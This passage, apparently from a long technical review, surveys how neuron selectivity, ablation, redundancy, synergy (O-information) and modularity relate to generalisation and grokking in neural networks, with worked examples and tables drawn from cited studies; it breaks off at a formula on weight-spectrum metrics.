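A neuron in a classifier is selective if it responds mainly to one class. Researchers can remove a neuron to test whether the network's accuracy depends on it. Removing a highly selective neuron often reduces overall accuracy no more than removing an unselective one. Image networks have also kept nearly all their accuracy after researchers trained away most of their neurons' selectivity.

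### Four measures of what a neuron responds to

Suppose that a neuron's average activation is 6 on pictures of cats, 2 on dogs and 1 on birds. Three measures need only these averages:

- **Class selectivity** compares the highest average, $\mu_{\max}$, with the mean of the averages for the other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

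 Here $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is 1.5, so the selectivity is 4.5/7.5 = 0.6.
- **Specialisation** divides each average by their sum to get shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for the $K$ classes, and measures how uneven the shares are:

$$1 - \frac{-\sum_g p_g \log p_g}{\log K}.$$

The shares are 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Their entropy is 0.85 and $\log 3$ is 1.10, so the specialisation is $1 - 0.85/1.10 = 0.23$. Purity is the largest share, 6/9 = 0.67.

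Selectivity, specialisation and purity all equal 1 if the neuron responds to a single class. If it responds equally to all $K$ classes, selectivity and specialisation are 0 but purity is $1/K$, so purity can be compared only between tasks with the same number of classes.

For a given number of classes, selectivity and purity always rank neurons in the same order, because both depend only on the largest share. Specialisation uses the other shares too. For example, a neuron with averages of 5, 5 and 0 across three classes and one with averages of 5, 2.5 and 2.5 both have a selectivity of 0.33 and a purity of 0.5. The first has a specialisation of 0.37 and the second only 0.05, because the first is inactive for one class while the second responds to all three.

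The fourth measure, the monosemanticity score, is the share of a neuron's squared activation that comes from one group of inputs. If the neuron above had activations of exactly 6, 2 and 1 for every picture of each kind, its score for cats would be 36/41 = 0.88. Squaring makes the preference look stronger. Language model researchers use "monosemantic" more loosely to describe a neuron that responds to one interpretable concept.

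None of these scores measures how reliably a neuron responds. A neuron that is active on one cat picture in a hundred, and on nothing else, scores 1 on all four. Selectivity also depends on the neuron's baseline. Adding 10 to every activation of the first neuron lowers its selectivity from 0.6 to 0.16, although the next layer can subtract the 10.

### Removing neurons from networks that memorise

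If a memorising network uses more of its neurons, removing a random one should be more likely to damage it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested this idea in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), using an MLP with two hidden layers for MNIST, a convolutional network with 11 layers for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet with 50 layers for ImageNet. They trained copies of each network with different shares of the labels shuffled, then set more and more neurons to zero in random order. In the convolutional networks, a "neuron" means a feature map, the output of one filter at every position in the image.

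The researchers tracked training accuracy because no network can generalise from shuffled labels. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than those trained on true labels, although more shuffling did not always make the loss faster.

Robustness to removal also correlated with generalisation when all the labels were correct. Among 192 CIFAR-10 networks with 96 combinations of hyperparameters, the area under the curve of accuracy against neurons removed had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When Morcos and colleagues used this area to choose among 48 random combinations, they picked one of the best five 83% of the time. The area is useful for choosing a network, but the correlation is between runs, and the hyperparameters may affect robustness and test accuracy separately.

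Removing too few neurons can give a misleading result if the network was trained with dropout. Networks trained with dropout on shuffled labels lost little accuracy until the share of neurons removed reached the share dropped during training. Beyond that point, they lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on true labels. A memorising network may store just enough copies of its information to withstand dropout.

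Morcos and colleagues then tested whether more selective neurons were more important, measuring importance by how much the test loss changed when they removed a neuron. The rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095 on MNIST. It was −0.428 on CIFAR-10, so removing a more selective feature map tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers had no correlation. Selective feature maps were also no more important than the others on ImageNet.

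They also found that batch normalisation made networks more robust to the removal of neurons and made their feature maps less selective. They suggested, based on this, that selective neurons might even be harmful.

### Damage that the average hides

Overall accuracy is a poor test of a neuron that helps recognise only a few classes. In a task with 365 equally common classes, misclassifying every example of one class lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points.

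Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a feature map affected accuracy on each class. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One feature map in the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing another that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

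For more than half of the feature maps in the same layer, removing that map alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, the largest drop will often look large by chance, so Zhou and colleagues compared these results with the removal of random combinations of feature maps, which did less damage to the worst-affected class. They also removed the feature maps most important to a given class one after another. Removing the first five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random ones made almost no difference.

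Removing more selective feature maps hurt the worst-affected class more, although, as Morcos and colleagues had found, it hurt overall accuracy less. A simple classifier used a feature map's selectivity for every class to predict which class would be damaged most by removing that map. It was right 38% of the time on networks it had not been trained on, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

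The two studies are therefore compatible and differ mainly over which kind of importance matters. The damage to each class reveals more about what a neuron does than the average damage.

### Changing selectivity during training

Later removal studies gave conflicting results, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews several of them. Kanda and colleagues again found that selectivity was not associated with better generalisation. Amjad and colleagues found the same when they removed neurons one at a time, but selectivity seemed to help when they removed many together. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes that benefit as mild and attributes the disagreement to redundancy, since removing one neuron has little effect if others carry the same information.

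Removing a selective neuron after training also can't show whether the network had to learn one, because the rest of the network developed with that neuron in place. Comparing networks with and without batch normalisation doesn't show this either, because batch normalisation changes much more than selectivity.

Leavitt and Morcos instead changed selectivity directly during training, with the loss

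$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \alpha\,\overline{SI},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\overline{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the hidden feature maps. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. If selectivity were necessary for good performance, penalising it should lower test accuracy. They trained each version with 20 random seeds.

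| Network and dataset | Change in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | None detectable |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Down about 1 point |

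Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, even the weakest reward lowered accuracy significantly, and a strong one brought it down to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos checked whether accuracy fell because the reward had silenced most feature maps, but the majority were still active on at least 80% of inputs after accuracy had clearly fallen.

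A network could satisfy the penalty without losing selectivity by spreading it over combinations of feature maps. To check for this, the researchers compared networks using a method that ignores rotations, rescalings and shifts of the activations. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other, so the penalty had done more than rearrange the activations. The highest selectivity they could recover from any linear combination of feature maps also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same.

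The experiments are strong evidence that these networks do not need much class selectivity, because the networks stayed accurate with almost none. The evidence that selectivity is harmful is weaker, because the penalty on selectivity may have improved ResNet-18 for other reasons, as many forms of regularisation do, and the reward for selectivity may have lowered accuracy by competing with the main loss.

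A network can classify without selective neurons. Suppose a neuron responds equally to five of ten classes and not at all to the rest. Its selectivity is only 0.38. Yet four such neurons, each responding to a suitable set of five classes, are enough to identify all ten, because each class can have its own pattern of active and inactive neurons.

The findings concern class selectivity in image classifiers. Neurons can also be selective for simpler features, such as the orientation of an edge. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Ukita in which removing orientation-selective neurons hurt accuracy more than removing other neurons.

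### Specialised neurons in clustered data

Some tasks may favour neurons that each handle one part of the data. In August 2026, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, studied a regression task in which the inputs fall into $K$ clusters. Each cluster $c$ has a centre $\mu_c$ and its own rule. The answer is

$$y = g_c(\langle x, v_c\rangle) + \text{noise},$$

where $v_c$ is the one direction that matters within the cluster and $g_c$ is a curve, such as a sine. The network has to work out which cluster an input belongs to and then apply that cluster's rule, but it never receives the cluster labels.

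They call a neuron specialised if its incoming weights $w$ lie almost entirely along the centre and the direction of a single cluster. When these two vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, the score is

$$S = \max_c \frac{\sqrt{\langle w,\mu_c\rangle^2 + \langle w,v_c\rangle^2}}{\|w\|},$$

and the threshold is 0.9. A neuron with a weight of 2 on the centre, 2 on the direction and 1 on something irrelevant scores $\sqrt{8}/3$, or 0.94. Unlike Leon's specialisation, this score uses weights alone. The monosemanticity score then measures whether a specialised neuron is active mainly on its own cluster.

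The main experiment used 25 clusters in 60 dimensions, 500,000 training examples and networks with 4,096 hidden neurons. Two networks used ordinary activation functions, ReLU and GELU. The other two used gated versions, ReGLU and SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums after passing one through a nonlinear function. In the table, the active neurons are the smallest set that makes up 99.9% of total importance, which is calculated from the sizes of the neurons' incoming and outgoing weights.

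| Activation function | Active neurons | Share of these that are specialised | Average monosemanticity of specialised neurons | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 0.65 | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 0.44 | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 0.95 | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 0.67 | 0.005 |

Specialisation results from training. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the directions of the weights, almost no neurons reached the threshold. A neuron equally active on every cluster would have a monosemanticity score of 0.04.

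But neither score ranks the four networks by test error. The GELU network has the largest share of specialised neurons and the second-highest error, and the ReGLU network has the highest monosemanticity but not the lowest error. Counting specialised neurons instead of taking their share also changes the ranking. Multiplying the first two columns gives about 610, 335, 180 and 144 specialised neurons, so the network with the smallest share has the largest number.

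Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that neurons can specialise well before a network has learned its task. In a simplified version of the task, with very small starting weights and unlimited data, every neuron's weights turn towards one randomly determined cluster while the network's output is still close to zero. With 25 clusters, 156 neurons are enough to cover all of them with 95% probability. The presence of specialised neurons therefore does not by itself indicate generalisation. The proof concerns only the direction of the weights, not monosemanticity.

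Specialisation seems to help most when there are many clusters. With one or two clusters, the networks did about as well as a Recursive Feature Machine, which learns which directions matter but uses the same directions for every input. With 50 clusters, the networks did clearly better, because the important directions of all the clusters together fill most of the space, so choosing one set of directions for every input no longer simplifies the task.

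A second theorem shows that, as the number of clusters $K$ grows, a number of examples proportional to $K^7$ is enough for a suitable network's error to approach zero, while the global method's error stays above zero if the number of examples is any fixed power of $K$. The proof constructs specialised neurons to show that a good network exists. It then considers the best-fitting network with limited weights, not one trained step by step, so it doesn't prove that specialisation explains the advantage of trained networks.

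Abedsoltan and colleagues deleted every neuron outside the active set. In the ReLU network, this raised the test error from 0.054 to 0.085, although the deleted neurons made up only 0.1% of the measured importance. Refitting the output weights brought the error back to 0.054, so the remaining neurons hold nearly all the information the network needs. Because these include both specialised and unspecialised neurons, the experiment also does not show which kind the network relies on.

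### How dead neurons distort an average

Averages over neurons can be misleading when many neurons are dead. In Leon's sparse parity experiments, the network without lateral inhibition and activation decorrelation was among the fastest to generalise, reaching perfect test accuracy at epoch 17, but its average purity was 0.096. With two classes, the larger share is at least 0.5 for any neuron that responds, so only dead neurons could bring the average this low.

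The reported average purity is only 0.096 because 83.3% of the neurons were dead. A dead neuron has no activity to divide into shares, so its purity is undefined, and the reported average is possible only if dead neurons were counted as about zero. The other 16.7% must then have an average purity of 0.096/0.167, or about 0.57. The same correction applies to other configurations.

| Mechanisms in use | Epoch of perfect test accuracy | Dead neurons | Purity, all neurons | Purity, live neurons |
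|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except inhibition and decorrelation | 17 | 83% | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| All except gain and threshold modulation | 17 | 56% | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| All except homeostasis and decorrelation | 35 | 27% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| All except input gating and structural plasticity | 62 | 14% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Only homeostasis and gain modulation | 66 | 61% | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The reported averages suggest that low purity goes with fast generalisation, but dead neurons would produce this relation regardless of what the live neurons do. In the fifteen fastest configurations, 71% of neurons were dead on average, so average purity could not exceed 0.29 even if every live neuron responded to only one class. In the fifteen slowest, almost no neurons were dead, so average purity could not be much below 0.5. A weaker negative relation may remain among live neurons, since the two fastest networks in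 the table still have relatively low purity, but the differences are much smaller.

Leon's average specialisation for the network in the top row, 0.024, must also count dead neurons as zero, and the same correction raises it to 0.14. With two classes, the corrected average purity of 0.57 allows an average specialisation of at most about 0.15, and only if every live neuron either responds to a single class or has no preference. The corrected specialisation is close to this limit, so about one live neuron in seven must respond almost exclusively to one class, while nearly all the others have almost no preference.

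Like Leon, Morcos and colleagues gave dead feature maps a selectivity of zero, so a network can appear less selective simply because more of its feature maps are dead. Reporting the share of dead neurons separately and averaging selectivity only over the rest avoids this.

On noisy XOR, where Leon's dense networks had almost no dead neurons, high purity accompanied generalisation. Average purity was 0.86 in the full model and 0.43 in the baseline that failed to generalise. The lowest possible value for four clusters is 0.25. But with only 35% of the input connections, the version without homeostasis and lateral inhibition also had an average purity of 0.43 and reached perfect test accuracy.

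### What a neuron responds to and what the network relies on

A neuron's selectivity describes which inputs activate it, while removing the neuron shows how much the finished network relies on it. The four-neuron network from the previous section, which computes the product of three signs from their sum $X$, shows how much these two measures can differ. For random signs, we can calculate each neuron's class selectivity and the network's accuracy after setting that neuron to zero.

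| Neuron | Average when the product is +1 | Average when it is −1 | Class selectivity | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| $\text{ReLU}(X+1)$ | 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 62.5% |
| $\text{ReLU}(X-1)$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 87.5% |
| $\text{ReLU}(-X-1)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 87.5% |

Removing a less selective neuron does more damage. Each of the two fully selective neurons responds to only one of the eight possible patterns of signs, so the network gets only that pattern wrong without it. The constant neuron carries no information about the input, but without it the output is zero whenever the product is +1, so the network gives no answer.

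The effect of removing a neuron also depends on what replaces its activation. Setting the constant neuron to its average value instead of zero changes nothing, so accuracy stays at 100%. But in Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, fixing feature maps at their average activation lowered accuracy more than setting them to zero.

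## Redundancy, synergy and modularity among neurons

Some structure is visible only across a group of neurons. Redundancy means that several neurons carry the same information, and synergy means that they jointly carry information that none of them carries alone. Modularity means that a network divides into groups whose neurons connect mostly with each other, or into groups that each serve a different task. Some studies have found that these properties change as a network learns, but no experiment has shown that any of them causes generalisation.

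### Correlation between pairs of neurons

The simplest measure of redundancy is the mean absolute correlation. For $n$ neurons it is

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|r_{ij}|,$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the Pearson correlation between the activations of neurons $i$ and $j$ across a set of inputs. If three neurons have correlations of 0.9, −0.6 and 0, the measure is 0.5. It doesn't change when a ReLU neuron's activations are ten times larger, so unlike the weight norm it ignores rescalings that leave the output the same. A dead neuron never varies, so its correlations are undefined and researchers have to leave it out.

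Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, tracked a closely related measure, the square root of the sum of the squared correlations, in a small network trained on MNIST. The neurons became strongly correlated within about 100 training steps. The correlations then weakened over the remaining 200,000 steps or so while accuracy kept rising, so the relation between redundancy and accuracy changed sign during training. In larger networks this reversal was weaker, and the neurons were most widely correlated at the end of training.

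Correlations also describe only pairs. For example, the exclusive-or of two random bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The pairwise correlations among these three bits are all zero, so the mean absolute correlation is zero, yet any two of the bits determine the third.

### Entropy and O-information

To measure relations among three or more neurons, researchers use entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity:

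$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, two independent fair coins have 2 bits, and a coin that always lands on heads has none. Entropy is also the average number of yes-or-no questions an ideal guesser would need to determine the outcome, as Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016) explain in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*.

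Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, combined entropies into the O-information, which indicates whether redundancy or synergy dominates in a group of $n$ variables:

$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(X_1,\dots,X_n) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(X_j) - H(X_{-j})\big].$$

Here $X_{-j}$ denotes all the variables except $X_j$. A positive value means redundancy dominates, and a negative value means synergy dominates. Two three-bit examples illustrate this.

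| | Three copies of one random bit | Two random bits and their exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of all three together | 1 | 2 |
| Entropy of each bit | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy of each pair | 1 | 2 |
| O-information | 1 + 3(1 − 1) = +1 | 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1 |

For two variables the O-information is always zero, so it measures only what goes beyond pairs.

The O-information also measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, so the two can cancel. If we combine the three copies and the three exclusive-or bits into one group of six, the O-information is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for six independent bits. It also describes how neurons relate to one another, not to the right answer. A network could have strong synergy among neurons whose activity has nothing to do with its task.

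### Synergy and redundancy during grokking

In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) measured O-information in a two-layer ReLU network with 250 hidden neurons. They trained the network on 40% of the addition table mod 97, using five random seeds for each setting.

There are far too many possible groups of 250 neurons to search, so Clauw and colleagues first grouped neurons with similar activations into ten clusters, then computed the O-information of every combination of clusters. They took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy. Because the two scores can come from different combinations, they can rise or fall together. Clauw and colleagues also rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1, so a plot of the two shows whether each rises or falls but not which is larger.

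With weight decay of 0.1, they divided training into five phases.

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Test performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | – |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls | Test loss peaks |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls | Test loss has a small peak |
| Delayed emergence | Rises | Rises | – |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | Test accuracy rises |

Clauw and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features separately, then combines them into a subnetwork that generalises, and finally removes the combinations it doesn't need. The measurements are consistent with this account but do not test it. Synergy peaks before generalisation and is already falling when test accuracy rises, so the correlation between the two within a run would change sign between phases of training.

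With weight decay of 2.0, the divergence and delayed emergence phases disappeared. Synergy reached a higher peak, decoupling followed immediately, and test accuracy rose sooner after training accuracy. Multiplying the starting weights by eight and holding the weight norm constant had the same effect without weight decay. In that setting, redundancy dropped first and synergy rose rapidly later.

Clauw and colleagues propose that an early peak in synergy predicts grokking. Networks with weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had such a peak and grokked, while networks with weight decay of 10 or 50 had lower synergy and did not. The networks that did not grok are weak negative controls, because such strong weight decay may stop a network from learning anything, as Doshi and colleagues found. Clauw and colleagues say the idea needs more models and statistical tests.

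Clauw and colleagues also took the neurons with high synergy during emergence, set all the others to zero and trained this smaller network alone. With weight decay of 2.0 it grokked in fewer epochs than the full network, and with the larger starting weights it took about as long. But in these settings the remaining neurons performed similarly when trained alone in the same way, so the experiment gives little reason to think that synergy made the selected neurons useful. Penalising synergy during training would be a more direct test, and they list a version of this as future work.

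### How far to trust the Gaussian estimate

Calculating exact entropies requires the probability of every combination of activations, which is impractical to obtain by counting for ten continuous variables. Clauw and colleagues instead estimated the entropies with the Gaussian copula method, which Ince and colleagues developed for brain recordings. The method ranks each variable's values, replaces them with normally distributed values in the same order, and calculates the entropies from the correlations between the transformed variables.

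This works for any distribution of the individual variables, but it assumes a particular form for the relations between them. Ince and colleagues point out that the resulting estimate of mutual information, the information that two variables share, is a lower bound. The O-information, however, adds some entropies and subtracts others, so its estimate can be too high or too low.

A Gaussian copula depends only on a matrix of pairwise correlations, as *Multivariate Gaussian Copula Mutual Information to Estimate Functional Connectivity* explains. An estimate based on it can detect some synergy but miss the rest. If $X_1$, $X_2$ and a noise term are independent and normal with equal variance, and $X_3$ is their sum, the Gaussian estimate correctly gives an O-information of about −0.21 bits. But if three quantities are related like the exclusive-or, and every pairwise correlation is zero, the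 estimate is zero however strong the synergy.

This matters for modular addition because the known solution multiplies waves. Over the full addition table, the product $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$ is uncorrelated with either factor, although the two factors together determine it. If the hidden neurons are related in this way, the estimate could miss the synergy most relevant to the task. Clauw and colleagues' measure is better understood as capturing only the part of synergy that shows up in correlations.

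Counting methods avoid the Gaussian assumption, but Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Bias in O-Information Estimation* that these methods make independent variables look synergistic when the sample is small. For three independent variables sorted into ten bins each, their approximation gives a spurious O-information of about −0.05 bits with 10,000 samples. The bias becomes severe once there are fewer samples than the 1,000 possible combinations of bins. They recommend comparing every result with simulated independent variables. Clauw and colleagues did not use bins, so these figures don't apply to their results. But picking the highest and lowest of about a thousand estimates can exaggerate both scores, and a baseline from shuffled activations would show by how much.

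### Does grokking turn redundancy into synergy?

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas, in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), conjectured that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy. Their definition of synergy, unlike the O-information, involves a target $Y$, such as the right answer. For two sources, it splits the information about the target into four parts:

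$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergistic}.$$

When a single source carries information about the answer, training immediately has a direction in which to change the weights. Synergistic information provides almost no such direction until several weights are already coordinated. In sparse parity, for example, no single sign in the input is correlated with the label. Training should therefore find redundant representations first and synergistic ones late and suddenly.

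Riedl and Rosas draw two predictions from this but have not tested either. Redundancy should dominate during memorisation and give way abruptly to synergy when the network generalises. Penalising relations among three or more neurons should also delay or prevent generalisation but leave memorisation intact.

Counting Clauw and colleagues' results as partial support seems generous, because synergy did increase before generalisation, but it was redundancy that rose with test accuracy. The four-part split is also hard to measure because it has four unknowns and only three equations, and researchers disagree about how to define the fourth. The full version also becomes intractable with six or more sources.

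Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, found a change in the opposite direction in a different kind of model, a tensor network. This method from quantum physics represents a very large array of numbers as a chain of small ones. The researchers trained a tensor network to sort tiny images of clothing into three classes and measured the O-information of its three output scores. The O-information was strongly negative at first and jumped to a positive peak as accuracy improved. On satellite images, which the model overfitted, it stayed negative.

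The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because scores for competing classes need not behave like hidden neurons. Pomarico and colleagues also use "grokking" loosely, since their model never fitted its training data. Training accuracy levelled off near 70%, and test accuracy on one of the three classes was below 10%.

### Causal emergence

Another measure concerns networks whose activity unfolds over time. A summary of a system is causally emergent if it predicts its own future better than the separate parts do. The centre of a flock of birds, for example, may predict the flock's direction better than individual birds can. For a summary $S$ of $N$ neurons with activations $a_1,\dots,a_N$, the measure is

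$$\Psi = I(S; S') - \big[I(a_1; S') + \dots + I(a_N; S')\big],$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $S'$ is the summary at the next time step. A positive value shows emergence, but a negative one is inconclusive. If the summary carries 2 bits about its next state and each of 500 neurons carries 0.01 bits, $\Psi$ is 2 − 5 = −3. The neurons might all carry the same 0.01 bits, in which case the sum counts it 500 times.

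Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied $\Psi$ to networks that predict the next step of a ten-dimensional signal. Each signal came from a system with three underlying variables, such as the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaos. Each network had 500 recurrent neurons with fixed random weights, followed by a narrow trained layer called a bottleneck. They trained the networks on three systems and tested them on three others.

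During training, $\Psi$ first fell and then rose to its highest value, while the prediction loss fell steadily. Rajpal and Goodman identify the turning point in $\Psi$ as grokking, but the loss had no plateau or jump. The 500 recurrent neurons also did not change during training, so the rise in $\Psi$ reflects a better summary of the same neurons rather than new synergy among them.

Trained networks whose summary predicted its own future better had lower prediction loss, including on the systems held out for testing. For a given level of self-prediction, loss was also lower when individual neurons predicted the summary less well. Both findings are correlations across runs, and the estimates again assume Gaussian variables, so they capture only linear relations.

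The study intervened on the bottleneck. Networks without it fitted the training signals but failed on rotated versions of them and on new systems. This is good evidence that the bottleneck helps in this design, but it does not isolate the effect of $\Psi$. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether emergence is necessary for generalisation.

### Modularity in the weights

A network has structural modularity if its connections lie mostly within groups of neurons. It has functional modularity if different parts of it perform different functions. Neither implies the other, because two groups with few connections between them might compute the same thing, and two groups that perform different functions might share most of their inputs.

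Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, studied the structural kind. They treated each neuron as a point and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link. For groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$, they computed

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)},$$

where $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of links leaving group $i$ and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the link strengths of every neuron in it. A low n-cut means high modularity.

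Suppose two inputs each link to their own hidden neuron with strength 4 and to the other's with strength 1. Each input and its hidden neuron form a group. The links leaving each group have a total strength of 2, and each group has a volume of 10, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. If all four links had equal strength, the n-cut would be 1.

Finding the best groups is computationally hard, so Filan and colleagues used a standard approximate method with 12 groups. A few large weights can produce some grouping by chance, so as a baseline they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and measured the n-cut again. The table covers MLPs with four hidden layers and 90% of their connections pruned. The last two rows use images of random pixels with random labels.

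| Training data and method | N-cut | After shuffling | Networks below all their shuffles | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 98.4% |
| MNIST, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, $\ell_1$ penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| 3,000 random images | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 | 100% | Chance |
| 60,000 random images | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 | 10% | Chance |

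Untrained networks had an n-cut above 10, so training and pruning usually made them more modular, but only modestly. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the share of a group's link strength that goes to other groups, which is still about 74% in the top row.

The bottom two rows are the most informative about generalisation. Networks that memorised 3,000 random labels were about as modular as networks that had learned to read digits. With 60,000 random images, which the networks could not memorise, modularity was no higher than in the shuffled versions. Structural modularity therefore accompanies fitting the training data, whether or not the network generalises. The MNIST rows also support this, because the n-cut varies widely among networks with almost the same test accuracy.

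Modularity also depends on the task. Filan and colleagues trained networks to add two digits modulo 10, placing the digits side by side in one image so that a network could process each half separately. Compared with their own shuffles, these networks were more modular than networks that saw two digits of the same class and only had to name that class.

Two interventions raised modularity directly. The first strengthened the starting weights within randomly chosen groups of neurons and weakened those between groups. On MNIST, this lowered the n-cut after pruning from 8.88 to 5.75 and left test accuracy at about 98%. The second added a penalty that favours modular weights, using a smaller network and shrunken images. With pruning, the n-cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, and test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, accuracy hardly changed.

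### Modularity in what the parts do

Shi, Ouyang and Qian measured functional modularity in networks that learn several tasks at once (*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, October 2026). Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons. It received two seven-bit inputs, $a$ and $b$, and had to output $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$, each in its own block of outputs.

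To find which weights each task depends on, they set one weight at a time to zero and recorded how much each block of outputs changed. For each task, they kept roughly the most important quarter of the weights in every layer, excluding any with almost no effect. Their modularity score $M$ is high if each important weight matters to only one task and low if the important weights matter about equally to all tasks. It resembles the inverse participation ratio for periodic neurons, with tasks in place of frequencies.

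The score $M$ depended on the layer and on the strength of an $\ell_1$ penalty. Without the penalty, the median $M$ after 5,000 epochs was 0.28 in the first layer, 0.38 in the second and 0.28 in the third. With a strong $\ell_1$ penalty, $M$ in the third layer rose from 0.52 at epoch 1,000 to 0.88 at epoch 5,000. The second layer levelled off at intermediate values, and the first stayed comparatively unspecialised. Several tasks therefore seem to share the first layer's computation. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights but rarely makes them zero, gave lower scores in the deeper layers.

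To test whether these parts do different jobs, Shi and colleagues deleted all weights outside those for one task. In the networks with the $\ell_1$ penalty, the remaining weights preserved most of the accuracy on their own task and did worse on the others. The parts could also be reused, which a high $M$ alone would not have shown. Without retraining, Shi and colleagues fed the output of the addition weights into the multiplication weights to compute $a(a+b)$. With strong penalties, this matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that task.

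None of this shows that functional modularity improves generalisation. Shi and colleagues report each part's accuracy relative to the full network, which does not show whether the penalty made the full network better or worse. They did compare full networks after giving one task five times its usual weight in the loss. Emphasising $ab$ or $a(a+b)$ improved accuracy on all five tasks, while emphasising $a^2$ or $b^2$ reduced accuracy on the other tasks. The parts were more specialised in the networks that improved on all five. But the researchers varied the loss rather than specialisation itself, so specialisation could have improved accuracy, better accuracy could have led to specialisation, or the new loss could have caused both.

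Wu and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, provide the closest thing to causal evidence. Reusing the connection pattern of a trained modular network helped a network with fresh weights learn, especially when capacity was limited. But the pattern, like the masks that Minegishi and colleagues transferred, also carries information about the earlier solution, so the benefit may not come from modularity itself.

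## The same measures in large pretrained models

Most of the networks discussed so far were small, and many were trained on the same examples thousands of times. During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and usually trains on each passage only once or a few times. Because each new batch is mostly text that the model hasn't trained on before, the training loss already reflects some generalisation. Researchers also have no single test score that defines generalisation. They may use the loss on new text, accuracy on sets of questions called benchmarks, or simply the fact that one model is known to be better than another.

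Several measures of structure change in orderly ways during pretraining. There is much less evidence that they track generalisation, and some of it comes from only a few checkpoints.

### Ranking published models without their data

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, analysed hundreds of published networks using only their weights. Besides norms, they used a weighted alpha, which combines each layer's power-law exponent $\alpha_l$ with its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max,l}$:

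$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l \log\lambda_{\max,l},$$

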